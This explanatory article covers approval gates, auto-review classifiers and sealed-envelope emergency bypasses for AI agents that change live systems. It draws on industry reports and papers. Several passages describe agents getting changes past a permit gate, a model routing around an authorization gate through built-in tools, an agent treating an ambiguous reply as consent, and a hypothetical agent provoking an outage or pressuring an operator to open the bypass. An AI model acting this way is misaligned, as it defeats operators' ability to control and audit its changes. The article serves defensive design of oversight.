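In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. About 62% of users had used that mode or had told the agent not to ask again about a shell command. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

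These figures are not rates of convenience use. Some of the sessions presumably ran in the isolated environments that Anthropic recommends, where the questions have less to protect. Anthropic does not say how many. A developer working on a personal project is also entitled to risk her own files, whereas the payments company's engineer would be risking other people's money.

Users who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, so they relied on stopping the agent instead of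 on a gate. That can work well while the agent edits files that the developer can restore, but it is much less useful against a single command that deletes a database before anyone can react.

### What the makers changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by having an AI model answer most of the questions. In April 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex in which a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that the old questions had harmed security because frustrated users switched to full access, wrote overly broad rules, or approved commands they did not understand.

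In an example based on 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex could carry out 9,280 inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system. Under the new one, the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of the refused actions, so only 3 questions reached a person.

Anthropic made a similar system, auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. Its classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot argue for an action's approval. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode also ignores the broadest of users' own rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

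These reviewers make mistakes too. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most testers had approved. In an earlier test, the classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says that in those cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which covers almost everything the payments company's agents do. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

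When too many routine actions need approval, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends moving the boundary with narrow, specific permissions, which doesn't require a better reviewer. This resembles the lesson of the Norwegian override logs, where frequent exceptions pointed to badly fitted rules. Neither company has published figures on whether fewer people now switch the checks off, which would be the best test of the new defaults. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration for the company's own staff that requires Codex to stay inside the sandbox, which rules out full access.

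### One change or every change

Cloudflare's comment and the coding agents' setting both let actions through unchecked, but they differ in almost every other way:

| | Comment on a merge request | Standing setting |
|---|---|---|
| What it releases | One change | Every action until someone turns the checks back on |
| When the person decides | With the change in front of her | Before the agent has proposed anything |
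| Who is likely to notice | Colleagues who read the merge request | Mainly the user |
| What a count shows | The number of changes released | At best, the number of sessions without checks |

OpenAI's illustration shows how much the last row matters. If the developer had turned on full access first, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have gone ahead, including the 7 that the reviewer refused. A log of bypasses would contain one entry, for the change of setting. If she had made full access her default months earlier, that day's log would be empty. Anthropic's *Permission modes* confirms that a user can choose a mode for one session or as the default for every session on a machine.

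A standing bypass also removes evidence about the gate. Even if the company records every command the agent runs, the record does not show which ones a reviewer would have refused, because no reviewer checked them. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed even logged or audited what their agents did.

A standing setting saves time and suits a sealed-off test machine, where a mistake does little harm. Requiring a comment on each of 720 harmless actions would recreate the problem that led people to turn the questions off. A one-time override is practical only if the gate seldom blocks legitimate work. Cloudflare's gate seems to meet that condition, but the early versions of the coding agents did not.

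Salerno and colleagues also warn toolmakers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may approve because they are tired. A setting changed during an emergency shouldn't be treated as a stable preference either. If the payments engineer switches the gate off at 3am to release one repair, she may forget to switch it back on, and by Monday the agents will have made hundreds of unchecked changes she never meant to allow. An override limited to that one repair avoids this because the gate stays on for every other change.

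### A gate that blocked the repair

In *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes what happened when he made a gate strict and left almost no way to override it. He runs Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during live concerts, and AI agents write much of its code. After the agents repeatedly ignored his written instructions, he built a gate that required a "permit" with every change. Each permit included the change's scope, its risk and a pointer to evidence that the tests had passed.

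Agents got changes past the gate nine times, and each time Meiklejohn had an agent add another safeguard. One of these safeguards contradicted another, so for a while nobody could submit any change. Later the gate worked as he intended and approved an animation that crashed nearly every page of the app. The paperwork was in order and the tests had passed, but the tests had checked the page only while it was loading.

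The crash came to light in April 2026, during a concert that many of the app's users were following. Undoing a change normally meant submitting another one, which had to pass the permit gate and the automated tests. Meiklejohn did not have the ten minutes this would take. As he put it, "the gate blocked the fire truck too". He instead rolled back three releases directly through the app's hosting provider.

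He therefore did have a bypass, though he had not designed it as one. It worked because he owned the hosting account and knew how to use it. An employee of a larger company might not have that access, and if she did, her use of it would not appear in the gate's records. A company that builds no override may still have a bypass, but nobody will be counting how often it is used.

This is one person's account of a small project, and Meiklejohn does not conclude that gates should be weaker. He wants a gate that agents cannot avoid and that tests whether the app works. People could still be allowed to override such a gate. A comment like Cloudflare's would have dealt with the permit, although the automated tests might still have taken several minutes. Advance approval for returning to the last working version would have been faster, and he would not have had to judge during a concert whether the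 situation justified breaking his own rules.

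## A sealed-envelope procedure for an AI agent platform, step by step

Meiklejohn could get around his own gate because his hosting provider still accepted instructions from him. The Sovereign Execution Broker, the 2026 design that keeps break-glass access away from agents, would close that route by having the cloud platform accept changes only from the broker, not from agents or developers' computers. If the payments company adopted this design, its engineer could not repair a server by hand when the gate failed, so the company would have to build a bypass deliberately.

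### The broker's emergency path

In He and Yu's design, an agent never holds a credential that can change a live system. It sends each proposal to an admission service, which signs a certificate for that one action if it approves. The agent then presents the certificate to the broker, which makes these checks:

- The signature is genuine, and the request matches the certificate.
- The certificate is still valid, and nobody has revoked it.
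- Nobody has used the certificate before.
- The servers are still in roughly the state they were in when the admission service approved the action.

If every check passes, the broker obtains a credential that lasts one or fifteen minutes, depending on the platform, makes the change and signs a record of it. The broker starts refusing all certificates within about five seconds of losing contact with the service that announces revocations.

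He and Yu sketch a proof that an agent cannot change a live system without a valid, unused certificate for that change. They assume that agents have no other credentials and that the platform refuses changes that bypass the broker. They then go through the ways an agent might try to cheat and show that each one is refused.

An emergency override does not fit this theorem, because its purpose is to make a change that has no certificate. He and Yu therefore give it a separate policy. A human operator signs an override request, and the broker checks that the signature matches an administrator's key and that the emergency policy allows the change. Every override triggers an alert and leaves a permanent record. He and Yu argue that overrides do not weaken the theorem, because it concerns what agents can do and agents never hold the override keys.

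The argument is sound for credentials, but it does not cover an agent that causes an uncertified change by persuading an operator to sign, without using a key itself.

The override also passes through the broker, which He and Yu describe as a single point of failure. If the broker crashes, it cannot check the operator's signature, so the emergency path has a circular dependency. The override would still help if the revocation service failed while the broker kept running. None of the nine scenarios in He and Yu's main security tests involved an override, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

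### Two designs that do not loosen on request

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) rules out this kind of bypass while the system is running. In RiskGate, the paper's system for supervising agents, each check can tighten the previous check's decision but never loosen it. The automatic controller can keep the current limits, tighten them or stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary worry that an attacker who could get the limits loosened would make dangerous behaviour look safe.

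The RiskGate paper proves that the controller always has a permitted move, but only because stopping is always permitted. Stopping the agents would not restore card payments. The paper leaves measuring RiskGate's performance to later work.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the gate on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. The gate ignores any claim of authority in the text an agent reads or writes and relies on the last message that a user signed cryptographically, so an agent cannot gain authority by writing "the owner has approved this as an emergency". In Kodathala's tests, the fully evaluated models refused between 38% and 100% of eight attack scenarios, and the gate blocked every dangerous action they attempted. But when the agent software's built-in tools stayed on, a model used those instead of going through the gate.

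The payments company should therefore look for unofficial bypasses before it designs an official one. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) calls this an unmediated-path audit, which lists every route by which an agent could change something outside its permitted area. The company can also keep RiskGate's rule for its agents and automated checks, and let only people loosen restrictions.

### An illustrative procedure

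The following procedure is an illustration for the payments company. Its numbers are starting points, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A printed card beside each envelope would read:

1. If the gate and card payments are both failing, stop the agents and go to the safe. Do not open the envelope yet.
2. Phone the other holders until one joins you, in person or by video.
3. When the gate has been down for ten minutes and customers still cannot pay, write both names, the time, the number of the change you want to release and your reason on the envelope.
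4. Open the envelope in view of the other person, and type the code on the machine beside the safe.
5. Both read the change itself, not the agent's description of it. Release it if you both agree.
6. Stay until payments recover, and undo the change if it makes things worse. The bypass closes after 60 minutes.
7. Put the torn envelope and its contents back in the safe for the reviewer.

The code works only on the gate in front of the payment servers. For an hour, it lets the two people release queued changes one at a time, while the gate stays on and everything else stays blocked. The log, alarms and emergency stop keep working, and the bypass screen has no control that turns them off. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* similarly recommends that any exception to failing closed be explicit, auditable and specific to one policy.

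An hour should be enough to release a repair, see that it failed and try another. A company whose repairs take longer could allow more time, but it should avoid letting people extend the hour with a click, since they would probably do so out of habit.

The bypass has to run on its own machine, with its own copy of the waiting changes, so that it still works when the gate fails. The payment servers must then accept changes from that machine as well as from the gate. This gives an attacker a second machine worth breaking into, and the company has to keep its agents off both.

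When the engineer releases a change, the bypass machine computes its hash and applies only the version with that hash. Otherwise someone could alter the proposal after she read it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes that will run and makes it single-use. It reports measurements showing that both properties are necessary.

That design also treats silence from an approver as a refusal. This is sensible for ordinary approvals, but during a gate outage it could lock the company out if a second person slept through a phone call. The company could let the first holder continue alone, on camera, after ten minutes of unanswered calls. The alert would show that she had acted alone, and the reviewer could check the call record.

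### Choosing the code

A computer picks each of the code's 20 characters at random from 32 symbols. These are the ten digits and 26 capital letters, except 0, O, 1 and I, which people confuse. Since 32 is 2⁵, each character contributes 5 bits, so the code has 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values.

The server can limit its form to a few guesses an hour, which would protect even a fairly short code. The code's length matters if someone steals the server's stored data and guesses on their own computers. The table is based on a trillion guesses a second.

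| Characters | Bits | Time to try every code |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | About 1 second |
| 12 | 60 | 13 days |
| 16 | 80 | 38,000 years |
| 20 | 100 | 40 billion years |

A thief trying every possible code would, on average, find the right one halfway through. The extra characters add very little work for the engineer, who can type five groups of four in well under a minute.

The server stores only a hash of the code. When someone types a code, the server hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash, so an agent that reads the server's files does not learn the code. SkyWalking, whose emergency login works only during a directory outage, also stores only a hash, but computes it with a deliberately slow method. This slows down each guess, which is important for passwords that people invent but hardly necessary for a random 100-bit code.

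A hash protects the code from an agent that can read the server, but an agent that can write to the server could replace the stored hash with the hash of a code it had chosen. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* therefore keeps the gate, its policy, its log and its auditor where the agent cannot write.

### Spending the code once

To enforce single use, the server must check that a code is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. If these steps were separate, two requests arriving within the same few milliseconds could both pass the check and open the bypass before either marked the code. He and Yu prevent this with a database table that does not allow duplicate entries. Each request first tries to add its certificate's number to the table, and a second attempt with the same number fails.

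The server marks the code as spent before it opens the bypass. If it crashes between these steps, the code is used up without anything being released. He and Yu accept losing certificates this way because an agent can apply for another. But the engineer cannot print and seal a new envelope at three in the morning, so she needs a second one prepared in advance.

The second envelope has its own number and code, and the company keeps it at another site with its own bypass machine. The separate codes also help to detect copies. If the server records a use of the code from envelope 1 while that envelope is still sealed in its safe, someone has a copy of the code.

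As soon as the server marks a code as spent, it alerts people outside the team, such as the head of security and a manager in another department. The alert should go through a service that the platform's agents do not maintain, such as an outside text-message provider. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends logging approvals, rejections, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. Separate logs would let the company count bypasses without searching through ordinary approvals.

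The code identifies an envelope but not the person using it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that an agent's actions should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. It found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three. To make each bypass traceable, the payments company can ask both people for their names on the screen, and the reviewer can then compare them with the names on the envelope.

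### Closing, review and upkeep

The bypass closes automatically after an hour. By the end of the next working day, someone who was not involved compares the reason on the envelope with what the engineers released. Once the gate is working, the company also runs each released change through it. If the gate rejects a change, the engineers may still have been right to release it, but they should explain why. Two people then seal a new envelope with a new code and number.

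Each month, someone outside the on-call rota checks both envelopes against a separate record of their numbers. Seals are easy to defeat, so the alert is better protection against a thief. When a holder leaves, the company changes the safe's combination. It also replaces the code if she may have seen it.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends talking through the instructions every quarter and carrying them out twice a year outside the live system. It covers emergencies in which agents fail and people take over their work, but the same schedule would suit sealed envelopes. According to AWS, the most dangerous common mistake is storing the instructions in a system that depends on whatever has failed, which the printed card avoids. For drills, the company can use a third envelope whose code opens a bypass on a test copy of the platform.

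### A log that shows later changes

The people who run the payments company's servers could edit an ordinary log after a bypass. A hash-chained log makes such edits easier to detect. Each entry gets a fingerprint that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *record*ᵢ)

*H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain in this example starts from an agreed value of 0000. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

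| Entry | Record | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:18, code from envelope 1 used | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 03:24, change 4417 released | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | 04:18, bypass closed | b204 | 59fa |

If someone later alters entry 2 to show change 4471, its fingerprint changes from b204 to, say, 93d7. Anyone who recomputes the chain will notice the mismatch. To hide the edit, whoever made it must also replace the fingerprint of entry 2 and every later entry, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it.

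An administrator who controls the log can do all that in a fraction of a second. The new chain might run 7c1e, 93d7, 0a6b and would pass every internal check. Only someone who had kept the old final value, 59fa, could detect the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run within the same area of control still requires trust in its operator.

The administrator could also delete entry 3. The first two entries would still form a valid chain, and the log would look as if the bypass had never closed. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, therefore lets a checker compare the log with a final fingerprint and an entry count stored elsewhere.

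The payments company can do this with little extra work by including the log's latest fingerprint and entry number in its alerts. Several people outside the team receive an alert on their phones whenever the log gets a new entry, and the administrators cannot change those copies. The company can also print both values on the label of the next envelope.

A hash chain protects only the entries that reach it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that it does not guarantee a complete record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' logs. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

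The bypass machine should therefore write the log, and the payment servers should keep their own list of the changes they accept. The reviewer can compare both with the envelopes. If the servers list a change that neither the gate nor the bypass released, someone has found another way to change them.

### Whether paper keeps the code from an agent

Software cannot read a code on paper in a closed safe, but it could read the code in the memory of the computer used to print it, or on the computer where a person later types it in.

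A typed code also works for anyone who obtains it. If an agent controlled the engineer's laptop or showed her a fake bypass form, it could take the code and use it before she did. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls for a named human to approve every high-risk action, possibly on a different device from the agent's. The machine beside the safe is such a device. It displays only the bypass form, and the server accepts codes only from that machine, so an agent that captures a code typed elsewhere can't use it. This requires the engineer to travel to the machine and the company to test that it still works.

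An agent can get around the need for the code by persuading someone to use it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* lists fatigue, automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), misplaced trust and time pressure among the reasons human approval fails, and an engineer handling an outage at night may be subject to all four. In one case from *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026), an agent treated a researcher's ambiguous "continué" as approval and immediately began installing software.

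An agent could also cause the emergency, for example by breaking a payment setting, and then offer a repair. Even without malice, an agent that has learned to finish tasks might start causing outages if people approve its changes faster during them, although none of these works reports an agent doing this to obtain a bypass. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on recent security incidents involving agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises evaluators to assume that an agent can find weaknesses in the system around it.

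The procedure has several protections against this. The holders stop the agents before opening the envelope, which disrupts little because the broken gate is already blocking the agents' changes. They confirm the emergency using a source the agents cannot alter, such as the card network's count of failed payments. They also read the change without the agent's explanation, as Anthropic's classifier does for Claude Code.

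These steps would not reliably stop an agent that had hidden a subtle fault in a plausible repair, because two tired people might read the repair carefully and still miss the fault. They can reduce the risk by restoring an earlier working configuration whenever that would solve the problem, since they then don't have to judge anything new.

### The gate is down

At 3:00 on a Sunday morning, the reviewing model runs out of memory and the gate starts blocking every change. Card payments begin to fail at 3:04. The engineer on call stops the agents. At 3:05 she phones another holder and leaves for the office, which is ten minutes away. By the time she reaches the safe, the gate has been down for more than ten minutes and customers still cannot pay, so both conditions hold.

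She writes on the envelope, opens it on a video call and types the code at 3:18. Both people read the repair, and she releases it at 3:24. Payments recover two minutes later, after a 22-minute outage that cost $22,000 at the earlier rate of $1,000 a minute. If she had waited at home until both conditions were met at 3:10, the outage would have cost another $5,000. It makes sense to let people fetch the envelope on suspicion, as long as they do not open it.

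### The gate blocks a good repair

Suppose instead that the gate is working and rejects the repair as dangerous. The engineer disagrees. She may be right, but the rejection is evidence against the repair, so she needs stronger reasons to release it than if the gate were down.

The size of the difference depends on how often the gate is wrong. Suppose that 98% of proposed changes are safe, but only 20% of those the gate rejects are safe. Suppose that an engineer reviewing changes accepts 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the harmful ones. The table shows the chance that a change is safe after one or two people have accepted it.

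| Situation | Before anyone reads it | One person accepts it | Two people accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate down | 98% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Gate rejected the change | 20% | 54% | 85% |

If 100 changes are rejected, 20 are safe and 80 are harmful. The engineer accepts 19 of the safe changes and 16 of the harmful ones, so only 19 of the 35 she accepts, or 54%, are safe.

These rates are invented, and the last column assumes that the two people make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if one has just told the other that the gate is wrong. Still, the example supports different rules for the two situations. One reader may be enough when the gate is down. When the gate has rejected the change, the company should require a second reader, who should form an opinion before hearing the first reader's. Even 85% leaves a considerable risk, so they should release the repair only if the outage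 is costly and they can undo the change.

The card's third step would also need different wording, because the gate has not been down for ten minutes. The new conditions could be that customers cannot pay, the gate has rejected the repair, and no pre-approved rollback would solve the problem.

### Nobody can log in

In the third case, the gate works but the company's login service has failed. If the engineer suspects an attack, she first stops the agents. She then signs in with a separate emergency login and leaves the gate's envelope sealed.

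The emergency login should carry only the right to approve changes. SkyWalking's emergency login gives full administrator powers by default, but its documentation suggests a lesser role for teams that do not need to manage users in an emergency. A SkyWalking session also stays open after the outage until it times out or the user logs out, so the payments company should keep the time limit short.

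If the company keeps both secrets in one safe, it should use envelopes of different colours, with the purpose printed in large letters. A tired person could easily pick up the wrong one.

### An agent asks for the envelope

An agent posts in the engineers' chat that the gate has deadlocked, payments will start failing in eight minutes, and opening envelope 1 is the fastest solution. All of this could be true, but the engineer should treat it as a report to check, not as a reason to open any envelope.

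She sends the gate a harmless test change and checks the card network's figures. If the gate approves the test, the agent is wrong about the deadlock, so she stops the agent and tells the security team. If the gate is down but payments are working, she can go to the safe but does not open the envelope. The eight-minute deadline is only the agent's prediction, and time pressure can keep her from thinking carefully.

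If payments do fail, she follows the card and stops all the agents, including the one that wrote to her. This does no harm if the agent was honest, because its repair is still in the queue. The rule may lose the company a few minutes of payments if the agent was right, but that seems reasonable to keep agents from deciding when people bypass their gate. The reviewer should also ask who first suggested using the envelope, since several suggestions from the same agent would be worth investigating even if each emergency was real.

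### Logs and oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor how the system operates and identify situations in which it may present a risk. The article does not require a hash chain. A bypass log would be useful evidence but would not satisfy the article on its own, because the AI system's own events must also be recorded.

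Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. "Override" here means that a person overrules the AI system, and the article does not call for a way to let the system's actions through unchecked. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a form of dual control.

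These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The list of high-risk systems includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might cover a large payments network. An agent that repairs payment servers is not high-risk just because money is involved. For a company running such a network, a bypass in which two people read each change would be much easier to reconcile with Article 14 than a setting that lets every change through.
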